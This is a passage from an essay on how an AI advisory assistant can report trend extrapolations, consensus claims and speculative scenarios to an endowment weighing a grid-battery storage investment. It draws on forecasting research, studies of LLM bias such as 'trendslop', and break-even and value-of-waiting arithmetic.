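This is doubtful evidence about accuracy because all 300 people forecast the same share price on the same date. If Nvidia had jumped that month, the optimistic forecasts would have been more accurate than the cautious ones. The shift towards optimism is better evidence, since it doesn't depend on the later price, but it also comes from a single stock, one well known for its rise. The experiment also can't separate the effect of trend-following from the effects of deference or lively conversation with peers. It tested forecasts only one month ahead, which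 tells us little about forecasts ten years ahead.

The finding is still a warning for the endowment. Its trustees are already looking at a chart of falling battery costs, and an assistant that confidently extends it may make them more certain without giving them any new information.

### A trend that broke upwards

A trend can speed up, as one did in AI in 2026, though clients usually worry that it will stall. Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and measure its loss, which is lower when the model predicts unseen text better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the company's record of this loss going back to GPT-3.5.

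In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed data from 13 models for METR, an AI evaluation group. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. After the trend broke in February 2026, it fell by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. A forecaster who extended the old trend that January had more than three years of steady data to rely on, but at the new rate OpenAI made the year's predicted progress in about seven weeks.

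The line a forecaster should extend now depends on what caused the break. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then collected two years of research gains at once. If so, the steep stretch is a catch-up that will end, and an average over the whole period is a better guide to the next few years. The steep line is the better guide if OpenAI has found a lastingly faster way to improve its models. I find the catch-up explanation plausible, but less than a year of data after the break is too little to tell whether it is right.

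The break also concerns only one measure, pretraining loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that this measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. Two broader indexes of AI capability show no matching break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). An adviser who reported that "AI progress is now seven times faster" would make the same mistake as one who inferred rising returns from falling battery costs.

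If battery costs made a similar break and started falling faster, anyone who hadn't bought yet would benefit. But if the endowment had just spent its money, it would face cheaper competitors sooner than planned.

### What a trend claim must state

A client can check a trend claim only if the adviser names the data series and the period it covers. "Battery costs" is too vague, since packs and complete projects have been getting cheaper at very different rates. The period matters because it sets both the slope of the trend and the width of the forecast range. Naming the series also lets the client notice when several analysts have extended the same one, so that their agreement adds little evidence.

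The range should come with the central figure, in the same sentence if possible. A reader who sees "63% cheaper by 2036" first and the range two paragraphs later will probably remember the 63%.

The claim also needs a reason for the trend to continue, because the past data alone don't contain one. For many technologies, the usual candidate is the experience curve, the observation that cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each time total past production doubles. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues tested it on 51 products in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) and found that it forecast about as well as simply extending the trend over time, as one would expect when production grows at a steady rate. The test can't show that production causes costs to fall, since lower prices also make people buy more.

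If production is the cause, though, the endowment can work out how fast production must grow for the trend to continue. Suppose each doubling cuts battery costs by 20%. To keep costs falling at 9.5% a year, total production must double about every 2.2 years, or grow roughly 22-fold in a decade. If doublings slowed to one every five years, costs after ten years would be 0.64 times today's instead of 0.37. Trends can also reach a floor. Farmer and Lafond note that fuel makes up about 40% of the cost of coal-fired electricity, so even much cheaper power plants could not bring the total below the cost of fuel.

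Finally, the assistant should say what would show that the trend has broken. A single bad year seldom would, because with the noise in the battery case, next year's cost could fall by 37% or rise by 29% and still be within the 95% range. A complete stall would also be hard to detect from costs alone. The average yearly change over *n* years has a standard error of 0.15/√*n*, so it would take nine years for the gap between a drift of −0.10 and no drift to reach two standard errors, and the endowment's ten years would be nearly over. Production figures would probably give an earlier signal, which is another reason to state why the trend should continue.

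For the endowment, the assistant could put all of this in a short paragraph:

> This is a trend extrapolation. Over the past ten years, the cost of a four-hour battery project has fallen by an average of 9.5% a year. If that continues, the cost in ten years will be about 0.37 times today's, with a 95% range of 0.08 to 1.68, and past forecasts of this kind suggest the range should be wider. I expect costs to keep falling because total production is still doubling about every two years. I would redo the forecast if doublings start to take four years or more, or if next year's cost is outside 0.63 to 1.29 times today's. The forecast does not cover what battery owners will earn.

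## Reporting a consensus

The battery reply's second sentence, that investors "regard storage as essential", is a consensus claim with no named source. It could be based on a survey of investors, similar forecasts from analysts, market prices, or only how common the idea was in the text the model learned from. A client can't tell from the sentence which kind of evidence the assistant has.

### Four things people call consensus

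A survey of experts is good evidence of what a known group believed on a known date, but those beliefs can be a poor guide to costs. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared energy cost forecasts from experts and formal models with actual costs in 2019. The models' ranges contained the actual cost more often. The models' central forecasts were also closer for five of six technologies, according to *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs*, an article from CORDIS, the EU's research news service. The longest horizon tested was ten years. In forecasts for 2030, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models did.

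Surveys also go out of date. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* describes a repeat survey in which experts revised their views after five years of falling costs. An assistant that quoted the earlier survey without its date would misreport what the experts now think.

Analysts' published forecasts are easier to find than surveys, and they usually include figures. In *Cost Projections for Utility-Scale Battery Storage*, Cole, Ramasamy and Turan (2025) collected battery forecasts from 17 organisations for NREL, a US government energy laboratory. They applied the smallest, median and largest projected falls in cost to their own estimate of the 2024 cost, which gives projected 2035 costs of $339, $243 and $147 per kilowatt-hour for a four-hour system. These figures include installation, permits and the developer's profit, so they aren't comparable with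 the pack prices quoted earlier.

The 17 forecasts are less independent than they look. Two come from Duke Energy companies and two from Entergy companies. Cole and colleagues left out many other published forecasts because they cited NREL's own earlier work, but kept any that had started from NREL's figures and then adjusted them. An assistant that counted search results would have counted NREL's opinion many times.

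Analysts may also leave their real views out of published forecasts. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, cites research suggesting that stock analysts may publish optimistic recommendations while giving fund managers more accurate information.

A market price reflects the views of people who lose money when they are wrong, and it can change within minutes of news. But it combines a forecast with the return buyers demand for waiting and taking risk. Suppose investors expect a storage project to pay $100 in ten years and want a return of 8% a year. They will pay about $46 for it today. If good news convinces them all that it will pay $150, the price rises to about $69, and anyone who buys at that price still expects 8% a year.

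So even if investors think storage is essential, the endowment has no reason to expect unusually strong returns, because the price it pays will already reflect that belief. It would need some advantage over other buyers, such as better information or less need for ready cash. And some of what it wants to know, such as evening power prices in 2036, probably has no actively traded price.

The last kind of consensus is whatever appears most often in a model's training text. McBride (2026), in *Mean Articulation Machines*, describes language models as machines that detect and generate patterns in text and are sensitive to how often things appear in their training data. Frequency is weak evidence of what people believe. Fifty websites can copy one press release, old articles can outnumber recent ones, and investors who decided against storage may have written nothing. An assistant that writes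 "experts agree" without looking up what any experts have said is probably reporting this kind of consensus.

### How much agreement is worth

Twenty analysts who agree may be worth only about two independent opinions. Suppose *n* forecasters have errors with the same variance, *σ*², and that any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of *ρ*. The error of their average forecast then has a variance of

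*σ*² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) / *n*.

With *m* independent forecasters, the variance would be *σ*²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent opinions that the group is worth:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

For twenty opinions with a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives 20/10.5, or about 1.9. The result can't exceed 1/*ρ*, however many opinions are added. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that the limits on what dependent sources can tell a decision-maker are often remarkably low.

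| Number of opinions | *ρ* = 0.2 | *ρ* = 0.5 | *ρ* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.07 |
| 20 | 4.2 | 1.9 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 1.98 | 1.11 |

If the analysts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, a twenty-first analyst adds the equivalent of about 0.004 independent opinions. An equally accurate forecaster whose errors were uncorrelated with the group's would add one. An assistant with limited time should therefore look for someone who uses different evidence before looking for more people who agree.

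*Combining Overlapping Information* (Clemen, 1987) studies experts whose opinions depend on each other because they share information. In the extreme case, analysts all extend the same trend, using the same cost series and the same years. They get the same answer, so reading more of their reports doesn't give the client a second opinion.

Personal adjustments to a shared trend do little to make analysts' forecasts independent. In the earlier battery example, the ten-year trend forecast's error has a standard deviation of about 0.67 on the log scale. Suppose each of 17 analysts adds an adjustment that is pure guesswork, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The shared error has a variance of 0.45 and the personal error 0.04, so the correlation between any two analysts' errors is 0.45/0.49, or about 0.92, and the 17 forecasts are equivalent to about 1.08 independent ones.

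Their forecasts would also look more certain than they are. They would differ from one another with a standard deviation of 0.2, but each forecast's total error would have a standard deviation of 0.7. A client who treated the spread of the forecasts as the range of possible costs would make that range 3.5 times too narrow. (Most of the shared error comes from future shocks, which would catch out analysts with separate data too, so a high correlation doesn't prove that anyone copied.)

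The formula assumes that errors average out to zero, and for batteries they may not. *Clean technology cost projections* cites studies showing that many projections remain too pessimistic about technologies such as solar power and batteries. Meng and colleagues found that forecasts by experts and from models both underestimated progress in almost all the technologies they checked. Averaging more forecasts does not remove an error they all share. NREL's 2025 projections were closest to the low case in its 2023 report, mainly because current costs had turned out lower.

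### The "trendslop" study

In March 2026, the *Harvard Business Review* published an experiment on what language models recommend when a company must choose between two strategies. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, tested seven models, two of them versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT, on seven choices:

- explore new markets or get more from the existing business
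- centralise or decentralise decisions
- favour short-term or long-term performance
- compete with rivals or collaborate with them
- innovate radically or in small steps
- offer a distinctive product or a standard one at low cost
- automate work or use technology to help the people who do it

The researchers averaged each model's answers over 50 runs. On most of the choices, the models favoured the same side. They overwhelmingly preferred distinctive products, long-term performance and helping workers. The models showed real variation only when choosing between new markets and the existing business, and even there ChatGPT favoured new markets. The researchers call this habit of picking fashionable ideas over reasoned solutions "trendslop".

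Better prompts made little difference. In more than 15,000 trials with ChatGPT-5, the researchers reversed the order of the options, told the model it was the manager, asked for pros and cons, and promised a reward for success. In the two choices where the fashionable answers were distinctive products and helping workers, the share of those answers never dropped by as much as 2%. In the other five choices, the share of fashionable answers moved up or down by 22% on average. Most of that change came from reversing the options, which made the fashionable answer 19% less likely.

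In at least 15,000 more trials, the researchers varied the client, describing companies in different industries, from start-ups to banks, in varying detail. This shifted the share of fashionable answers by an average of 11%, again in either direction.

When ChatGPT didn't have to choose, it often recommended both options, a tendency the researchers call the "hybrid trap". A company that tries to be both the cheapest and the most distinctive may end up neither, because the two strategies need different capabilities. The warning applies less directly to investors. An endowment can sensibly put 5% into storage now and decide about the rest later, provided the assistant explains what the delay is for.

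### Popular answers and right answers

Romasanta and colleagues attribute the models' praise for distinctive products to the training text, in which business writers praise such products far more often than efficient supply chains. They point out that the strategy scholar Michael Porter considered low-cost leadership a viable and often superior position, and that Walmart and Costco built huge businesses on it.

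But the study has no correct answers to compare against, so the favoured options may simply be right more often. For example, only one company in a market can have the lowest costs, so a consultant who knew nothing else about a client might reasonably tell it to be distinctive.

A forced choice also exaggerates mild preferences. If a model assigns a 60% chance to the distinctive product being the better strategy, its best answer is that product every time, and 50 runs will show a 100% preference. A well-informed adviser would score near the middle of the scale only if it had no reason to favor either option, yet Romasanta and colleagues expected neutral models to score there. Asking for a probability would have distinguished a slight preference from a strong one.

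The small effect of context looks more damaging, since a good adviser should respond to the client's circumstances. But knowing that a client is a bank or a construction company doesn't show that it should compete on price. A fairer test would use companies for which the unfashionable option is clearly right. *Strategy Trendslop as Parasitic Spontaneous Order*, a pilot replication with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, also provides some contrary evidence. A specific description of the organisation could completely reverse GPT-4o's recommendation, though the pilot had only 240 runs across two models, four choices and three kinds of prompt, or about ten for each combination.

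The effect of option order is harder to justify, because no theory of strategy explains why an answer should change when two options swap places. It shows that something other than strategic reasoning affects the answers, but not that popular text is responsible. Popular text probably explains some of the pattern, though this experiment can't establish how much.

### Preferences when the evidence is balanced

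*Incumbent Advantage* (2026) avoided the problem of one answer being right by having models choose between a real brand and an invented one with identical specifications. The models favoured the real brand. Adding evidence-like claims, such as clinical trials or user testimonials, to the invented brand's description overcame that preference 50 to 73% of the time, while sales pressure such as scarcity did so about 10 to 13% of the time. This supports the popularity explanation, although a familiar brand can be a reasonable tiebreaker if its maker is more likely to honour a warranty.

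Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, Not Your View*, similarly gave six models equal numbers of invented arguments for buying and selling shares in each of 427 large American companies. Every argument claimed a 5% effect on the share price, and the models had to answer "buy" or "sell". Because the two sides were balanced, a consistent answer had to come from something other than the arguments.

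Four of the six models gave significantly more one-sided answers about larger companies. On a scale where 0 means an even split and 1 means the same answer every time, DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.86 for the largest quarter of companies and 0.67 for the smallest. GPT-4.1 scored nearly the same for both, at 0.43 and 0.40. Lee and colleagues interpret the result as a preference for large companies and attribute it to the greater volume of text about them. But their score ignores direction, so a model that always sold a company would score as high as one that always bought it. The more one-sided answers about large companies may therefore be favourable or unfavourable.

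The models' leanings also differed by sector. Llama 4 Scout was most one-sided about energy companies, DeepSeek-V3 about technology and Qwen3 about utilities. An endowment asking about grid batteries could therefore get different answers from different assistants given the same evidence.

In a separate test, four models significantly favoured arguments for betting against recent price movements. GPT-4o tended to do the opposite and extend trends when given only figures, so a model's behaviour with numbers may not predict its behaviour with arguments. Even when each argument against a model's preference claimed a 15% effect and each argument for it claimed 5%, most models changed their decision less than 60% of the time. Lee and colleagues caution that newer reasoning models might just compare the percentages, which would make this test uninformative about them.

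*Your AI, On a Dial* (Park, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) repeated the balanced test on five models with a score that does record direction. Llama 4 Scout chose "buy" about 81% of the time and a small Qwen3 model about 79%. The other three were close to even. A tendency to buy can be a sensible tiebreaker, since shares rise more often than they fall, and Park and colleagues argue that no single neutral position suits every investor. But that tendency is a poor basis for a claim about a particular investment, because the model would have chosen "buy" for most others.

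### Asking several assistants

A client who worries about one assistant's preferences may ask two more and take the majority view. This works only if the assistants make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice.

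More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when different companies had built them. Faulty answer keys could explain part of this, since accurate models would agree on correct answers that the key marks wrong. Still, a second opinion from another leading company's model protects against mistakes less than it seems to.

Zhang's study measured the problem in live investment calls. From February to November 2026, Zhang collected daily calls from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large American stocks, mostly in technology. Zhang then checked each call against the share price about a month later. When all three models made a call on the same stock, all three calls were "buy" 97.0% of the time in calm markets and 95.6% of the time after the market had fallen.

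The correlation between the three models' errors was 0.96, so they were equivalent to 3/(1 + 2 × 0.96), or 1.03, independent voters. Their average accuracy, *p*, was about 60%. Three independent voters of that accuracy would have a correct majority 3*p*² − 2*p*³ of the time, or 64.9%. The models' majority was right 59.9% of the time, about as often as a single model.

The correlation is nearly automatic here, because models that all give a "buy" rating will be right or wrong together. Zhang also counted only the cases where every model's rating was "buy" or "sell", which excluded any stock that one of them rated "hold". Overall, 27.5% of DeepSeek's ratings were "sell", so many of the models' disagreements probably fell outside the count.

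Their agreement had some value. Stocks that all three recommended rose 61.9% of the time in calm markets, compared with 53.2% for all the stocks in the record. After a fall, the figures were 69.0% and 61.9%. Some of that advantage may come from picking riskier stocks. The study has only 177 scored joint calls, from one person's records over nine months, and provides little evidence about ten-year forecasts. Even so, the endowment should not treat agreement among three AI systems as three independent judgments.

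### What a consensus claim must state

An assistant that reports a consensus should name the group that holds it and the date the group formed its view, which may be well before publication. For example, NREL finished its work in February 2025 and took no account of later tariff changes, so even a forecast from the current report may be missing something important. If the assistant can't name the group and the date, it should drop the word "consensus" and write something like "I often see this view, but I found no survey of investors."

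The client also needs the spread of views, with a warning that it isn't a probability range, and some account of how independent the views are. Nobody will usually have measured the correlation. The assistant can still check whether the forecasters cite one another, use the same data or belong to the same company. For battery costs, it could write:

> This is a consensus view from early 2025. NREL collected forecasts from 17 organisations. It applied the median forecast to its own estimate of current costs and got $243 per kilowatt-hour for a four-hour American battery system in 2035. The lowest forecast gave $147 and the highest $339, but the actual cost could fall outside that range. Some of the forecasts started from NREL's earlier figures, so I would count them as far fewer than 17 independent opinions. I expect a cost below the median, because forecasts of this kind have tended to be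 too high. These cost forecasts don't predict what a storage fund will earn.

The assistant includes the sentence beginning "I expect" because a client asking for advice needs to know whether it agrees. Its agreement adds almost nothing if it formed its view by reading the same forecasts, and it should admit that. If it disagrees, it should give the evidence that the group missed or weighed differently. For example, BloombergNEF forecasts that the lifetime cost of storage will be $58 per megawatt-hour in 2035, according to Energy Connects' *Costs of Big Batteries Are Tumbling and Can Boost Clean Power* (2026). An assistant that expects $45 should be able to name the assumption that explains the $13 difference.

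## Speculation, scenarios and the decision

The battery reply's third sentence, that early investors will get the best sites and earn strong returns, is speculation, and most of the recommendation depends on it.

Speculation can take the form of a causal story, such as the earlier one about competitors shrinking battery owners' returns, and a client can question each step. It can also be an analogy. For example, solar farms all sell power at midday, which lowers midday prices, so batteries may lower evening prices in the same way. The analogy is imperfect because a battery's owner can choose when to sell. A scenario is a longer description of how the future might go, usually with several causal steps and some background detail. All three can be convincing for reasons that have little to do with how likely they are to be right.

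### Why detail is convincing

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983), describes a study of 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance that, in the same year, Russia would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations.

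An invasion and a suspension together can't be likelier than a suspension alone, because the suspension happens in both cases. Yet the average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.47% for the two together and 0.14% for the suspension alone. This error, judging two events together to be likelier than one of them alone, is called the conjunction fallacy. Students also made it when they estimated the chance of a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people. Their estimate was 2.2% for a flood anywhere in North America from any cause, and 3.1% for one caused by an earthquake in California.

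The online essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that each forecaster saw only one version, so nobody could have misread "suspension" as "suspension without an invasion". But mentioning Poland may have reminded one group of a cause that the other hadn't thought of, in which case the error was a failure of imagination. Either way, mentioning a plausible cause made the outcome seem more likely.

In another experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked each student what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Sixty-five percent of the students gave the second group the higher figure, which is impossible. The error rate fell to 31% when students first estimated how many of the men were over 55, and to 25% when the question was about 100 men instead of percentages. An assistant can use both remedies by estimating each part of a story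 separately and then asking, "Out of 100 futures like this one, in how many does the fund succeed?"

AI models can make the error too. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a specialised model that returns choices and probabilities instead of text. Jev answered a classic version of the problem correctly all 500 times. It got a reworded version wrong all 500 times, with average confidence of about 95%. Across 30 such tasks, it broke the rule in 54% of its responses.

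*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested whether 29 language models make the related mistake of inferring "probably A and B" from "probably A" and "probably B". If two independent events each have a 60% chance, both will happen only 36% of the time. On average, the models rejected the inference 52% of the time when the sentences were about two people at one event, and 39% when they were about one person doing two things. Claude Opus 4.7 rejected it at least 99% of the time in both versions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 96% to 56%.

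In the second version, the models had to judge whether someone who will probably attend an event and probably give a presentation will probably do both. This is a slightly unfair test because the two tend to go together. Many of the models were also small, and the researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning where they could. The results still give clients a reason to be wary when an assistant combines several statements containing "probably".

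### A chain of conditions

The assistant has to define success before it can estimate how likely the early-investor story is. Suppose success means that the storage fund earns more than a stock index over the ten years. The table lists what must happen for the story to come true, with invented probabilities.

| Condition | Chance, if the conditions above hold | Chance of the story so far |
|---|---|---|
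| Demand for storage keeps growing | 90% | 90% |
| The fund gets good sites at a fair price | 70% | 63% |
| The gap between midday and evening prices stays wide | 60% | 38% |
| Market rules still let batteries profit from the gap | 80% | 30% |
| The manager runs the batteries well and charges reasonable fees | 80% | 24% |

Each of the five conditions is more likely than not to hold, but the chance that all five hold is less than one in four. The middle column matters because the conditions affect one another. Strong demand, for example, makes a wide price gap more likely. If the same figures did not account for these connections, the chance of all five holding could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

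This method can also be too pessimistic. The fund might succeed another way, for instance by signing long contracts before prices fall. If it has a 20% chance of success when the story fails, its total chance is 24% + 76% × 20%, or about 39%. A skeptic could also make almost any story look unlikely by splitting it into more steps. Five steps at 90% each give 59%, and ten give 35%. The chain should therefore include only conditions that the story needs.

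Writing the chain down at least lets the client disagree with a particular number. AI forecasting systems often leave it out. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) describes how they gather evidence, weigh it in prose and then give a probability without showing how they derived it. The paper proposes a system that starts from a numerical baseline where it can find one and adjusts it factor by factor, so that a reader can check each change.

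Tversky and Kahneman describe a related danger in using scenarios to judge probability. A plan's success is easy to picture because it follows one sequence of likely steps. Failure can happen in many ways, each unlikely, so people tend to underestimate its probability even when it is as probable as success.

### Small risks over ten years

Some risks return every year. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that regulators change the market rules in a way that ruins the fund. The chance that this happens at least once in *T* years, if the yearly risk is *f*, is

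1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*.

A risk of 5% a year comes to 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, over ten years. Tetlock and colleagues describe two common shortcuts that give the wrong answer. Adding the yearly risks gives 50%, which is too high, and over 25 years it would give an impossible 125%. Averaging them gives 5%, which is far too low, and a client who hears "5% a year" but remembers only "5%" makes the same error.

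The forecasters in Tetlock's long-range study did better than either shortcut, but those who put the five-year risk at 10% or more mostly raised it too little for longer periods. They may have stayed too close to their first number, or they may have expected the risk to fall over time, in which case the formula was the wrong standard.

The formula assumes the risk is the same each year and the adviser knows what it is. Suppose the adviser thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 1% or 9%. The average is still 5%, but the ten-year risk is the average of 10% and 61%, or about 35%.

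The formula can also be used to check the rest of the answer. The table gave market rules an 80% chance of staying favourable for ten years, which implies a yearly risk of about 2.2%. An assistant that believed the yearly risk was 5% would have to lower the 80% to 60%, which would lower the probability of the early-investor story from 24% to 18%.

### Whether to give a probability at all

Economists have argued for a century about whether numbers like these mean anything. In 1921, Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they can't. John Maynard Keynes later gave examples of uncertainty, including the price of copper in twenty years and the obsolescence of a new invention, and wrote, "We simply do not know." The endowment's question looks a lot like his examples.

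In the policy brief *Radical Uncertainty*, Kay (2020) defends Knight and Keynes. The brief has the same title and argument as a book he wrote with Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England. According to a passage quoted in ACCA's *Radical uncertainty* (2020), Kay and King think most decisions in business and finance are too complex and too loosely defined for probabilities to guide them.

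The mathematicians Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti held the opposing view, that a probability is a person's degree of belief and shows in the bets that person would accept. Ramsey argued that anyone whose degrees of belief are inconsistent can be made to lose money for certain. Suppose a trustee thinks there is a 60% chance that the fund will beat the index and a 50% chance that it won't. The trustee should be willing to pay $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if the fund beats the index, and $50 for a ticket that pays $100 if it doesn't. The two tickets cost $110 together and exactly one will pay out, so the trustee loses $10 either way. Economists call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

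Kay replies that sensible people decline most bets because a stranger who offers one probably knows more than they do, so the rational answer is "I don't know." That is a good reason to decline a bet, but the endowment can't avoid its decision. Keeping the money in a stock index is also a choice, and it will turn out badly if storage does well. On this view, every decision implies a probability, and the trustees might as well discuss it openly.

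The implied probability is less precise than that argument suggests. If the endowment's trustees invest, they act as though success is likely enough to justify the risk, but in some cases either a 45% or a 90% chance would justify it. If they decline, they may think success is unlikely, or they may be unable to afford the loss.

Kay's best argument is that invented numbers mislead people. He objects in particular to simulations that repeatedly make up numbers, because a collection of guesses about the same thing is not a probability distribution. The 39% above is open to this criticism because it came from multiplying guesses, and a client who saw it alone might think somebody had measured it. King and Kay, in *Radical Uncertainty*, call this "spurious precision".

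In R-bloggers' *Reading 'Radical Uncertainty'* (2026), a statistician reviewing their book accepts that good probability models are often unavailable, then asks what people should do in that case. An adviser who leaves out the number still has to recommend something, so the recommendation still rests on a guess, but one that is harder to question. The statistician also notes that statisticians routinely work with probabilities of probabilities, so an adviser who is unsure of 39% can give a range, such as 25 to 55%.

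Kay recommends robust plans, meaning plans that are good enough across many possible futures. He suggests dividing a system into parts that can fail separately and keeping more in reserve than seems necessary. For the endowment, that could mean a smaller investment and more cash. The advice is sensible, but no plan survives everything, and deciding which dangers to prepare for requires some view of how likely they are. In their book, Kay and King warned readers to expect an epidemic caused by a virus that did not yet exist. They gave no number, but the warning was useful because they told readers that an epidemic was likely enough to prepare for.

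The skeptics are right that a bare number can give a false impression of knowledge. They go too far if they mean that nobody should put a probability on any ten-year question, since Tetlock's forecasters beat simple baselines on some such questions. An assistant can give its estimate as a range and show the guesses behind it. It can also do useful arithmetic for a client who rejects the estimate.

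### Do scenarios improve decisions?

Kay's approach resembles scenario planning, in which managers describe several possible futures and test their plans against each one. The method became well known after the oil company Shell responded successfully to the 1973 oil crisis. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* describes a credit union whose only corporate sponsor was Enron. The credit union survived Enron's collapse because its managers had considered scenarios without Enron and reduced their dependence on it. Such stories are weak evidence, because few people write about scenarios that misled a company.

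*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) reports the most relevant experiments. Experts at three American transport agencies judged real investments with a 30-year horizon, before and after day-long workshops. Using several scenarios didn't make them more or less confident overall. In one workshop, average confidence was 81% both before and after.

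Working with a single scenario changed the experts' opinions. When they changed their minds about an investment that looked useful in their assigned scenario, 63% of the changes were in its favour, compared with 47% for all investments. When the investment looked wasteful in the scenario, 69% of the changes were against it. The battery reply contains a single scenario, in which early investors win, so it could have the same effect on the trustees.

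In the third workshop, experts chose between specific projects and more flexible ways of spending the money. The share choosing the least flexible option fell from 65% to 50% after they had seen several scenarios. The workshop had no control group, so a day of discussion without scenarios might have had the same effect. The researchers' significance test also treated the 351 pairs of choices as independent, although they came from only 27 people.

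*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) compared two groups asked to recommend a way to manage a fishery, one using scenarios and the other using forecasts. The scenario group more often chose strategies that worked across the whole range of uncertainty, largely because they paid more attention to the worst cases. Meissner and Wulf (2013) found that scenario planning improved decision quality among 252 management students, but according to Phadnis and colleagues, the students rated that quality themselves.

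These studies give fair evidence that considering several scenarios leads people towards flexible and robust choices, but none shows that the choices turned out better. Much also depends on how seriously people take the exercise. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) promotes the method but also describes a study of climate scenarios at 24 large Australian companies. Many of the companies treated the exercise as box-ticking, and most gave little detail about how the scenarios had affected their strategy.

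### The break-even probability

An adviser can often help a client decide without settling how likely success is. Suppose the endowment would end up $60 million ahead of a stock index if storage succeeds and $40 million behind if it fails. With a probability of success *p*, the expected gain from investing is

60*p* − 40(1 − *p*).

This is zero at the break-even probability, when *p* is 40/(60 + 40), or 0.4. The assistant can ask the trustees whether they think success is more likely than 40%. They don't need to choose between 55% and 75%, because both lead to the same decision. Someone who distrusts probabilities can ask whether the case for success is clearly strong enough to exceed that threshold.

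The gain and loss are guesses as well, so the assistant should vary them. If the gain could be from $40 million to $80 million and the loss from $30 million to $50 million, the break-even probability could be from 27% to 56%. Trustees who think success has a 70% chance can invest without settling the exact amounts, while those who think it has a 45% chance need better figures. The calculation also treats a dollar lost as equal to a dollar gained. If a loss would force the university to cut scholarships, the trustees might count the $40 million loss as $60 million, which raises the break-even probability to 50%.

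### The value of waiting

The 40% figure assumes the endowment must invest now or never. Locking up money for ten years is hard to reverse, but if the endowment waits, it can still choose to invest later. Suppose it will know in three years whether storage will succeed, and would still get half the gain by investing then. The table uses the earlier estimate of 39% and shows results in millions of dollars.

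| Choice | If storage succeeds | If it fails | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invest the full 15% now | +60 | −40 | −1 |
| Invest 5% now and decide on the rest in three years | +40 | −13 | +7 |
| Wait three years, then decide | +30 | 0 | +12 |

Waiting has the best expected result here unless the chance of success is above 57%, in which case investing everything now is better. In practice, three years won't settle the question, but even if the endowment's view by then had only an 80% chance of being right, waiting would be worth about $4.5 million, still more than investing now.

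The cost of waiting is therefore crucial. If early investors really do take nearly all the good sites, a late investor might get only a tenth of the gain, and the 57% threshold would drop to 43%. That is why the reply's claim about early investors needs evidence. Investing a small amount first makes sense if it gets the endowment something it couldn't get by waiting, such as a guaranteed place in the fund or access to its operating data.

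Chermack and colleagues describe a more elaborate version of this comparison, called "option games", which also accounts for what competitors will do. It combines scenarios with methods for valuing flexibility, and one of its worked examples is an airport that expands in stages.

### Signs that would change the advice

If the endowment waits, it needs to watch for early signs that are much more likely in one outcome than in the other and that appear while it can still act. For storage, one candidate is the gap between midday and evening prices shrinking by more than a quarter over the next two years.

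Suppose the chance of such a fall is 60% if the investment is going to fail and 20% if it is going to succeed. Seeing the fall would lower the estimated chance of success from 39% to about 18%, and not seeing it would raise the estimate to about 56%. These are on opposite sides of the 40% break-even point, so the sign is worth watching. The endowment can ignore a sign that would only move the estimate from 39% to 37%.

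As with any checkable forecast, the assistant should name the measure, the threshold and the date in advance. It could tell the endowment:

> The claim that early investors will earn strong returns is speculation. My best guess is a 39% chance that this fund beats a stock index over ten years, but a reasonable estimate could range from 25% to 55%. If you had to decide now, you would need a chance above 40%. If you can wait three years and still get half the gain, you would need about 57% to justify investing now, so I would not commit the 15% today. I would look again at the end of 2028. If the gap between midday and evening prices has shrunk by more than a quarter, I would probably advise against investing. If it hasn't, the case for investing will be stronger. I would reconsider sooner if the manager can show that good sites are running out.

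If the trustees invest anyway, they will benefit from the same signs only if they can still act on them. Before signing, they could ask for the right to stop later payments or sell their stake if the price gap shrinks.

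## Wording the uncertainty

An assistant that puts the storage fund's chance of success at 39% could defensibly call success "possible", "unlikely" or "about as likely as not". A trustee could easily read these as three different forecasts.

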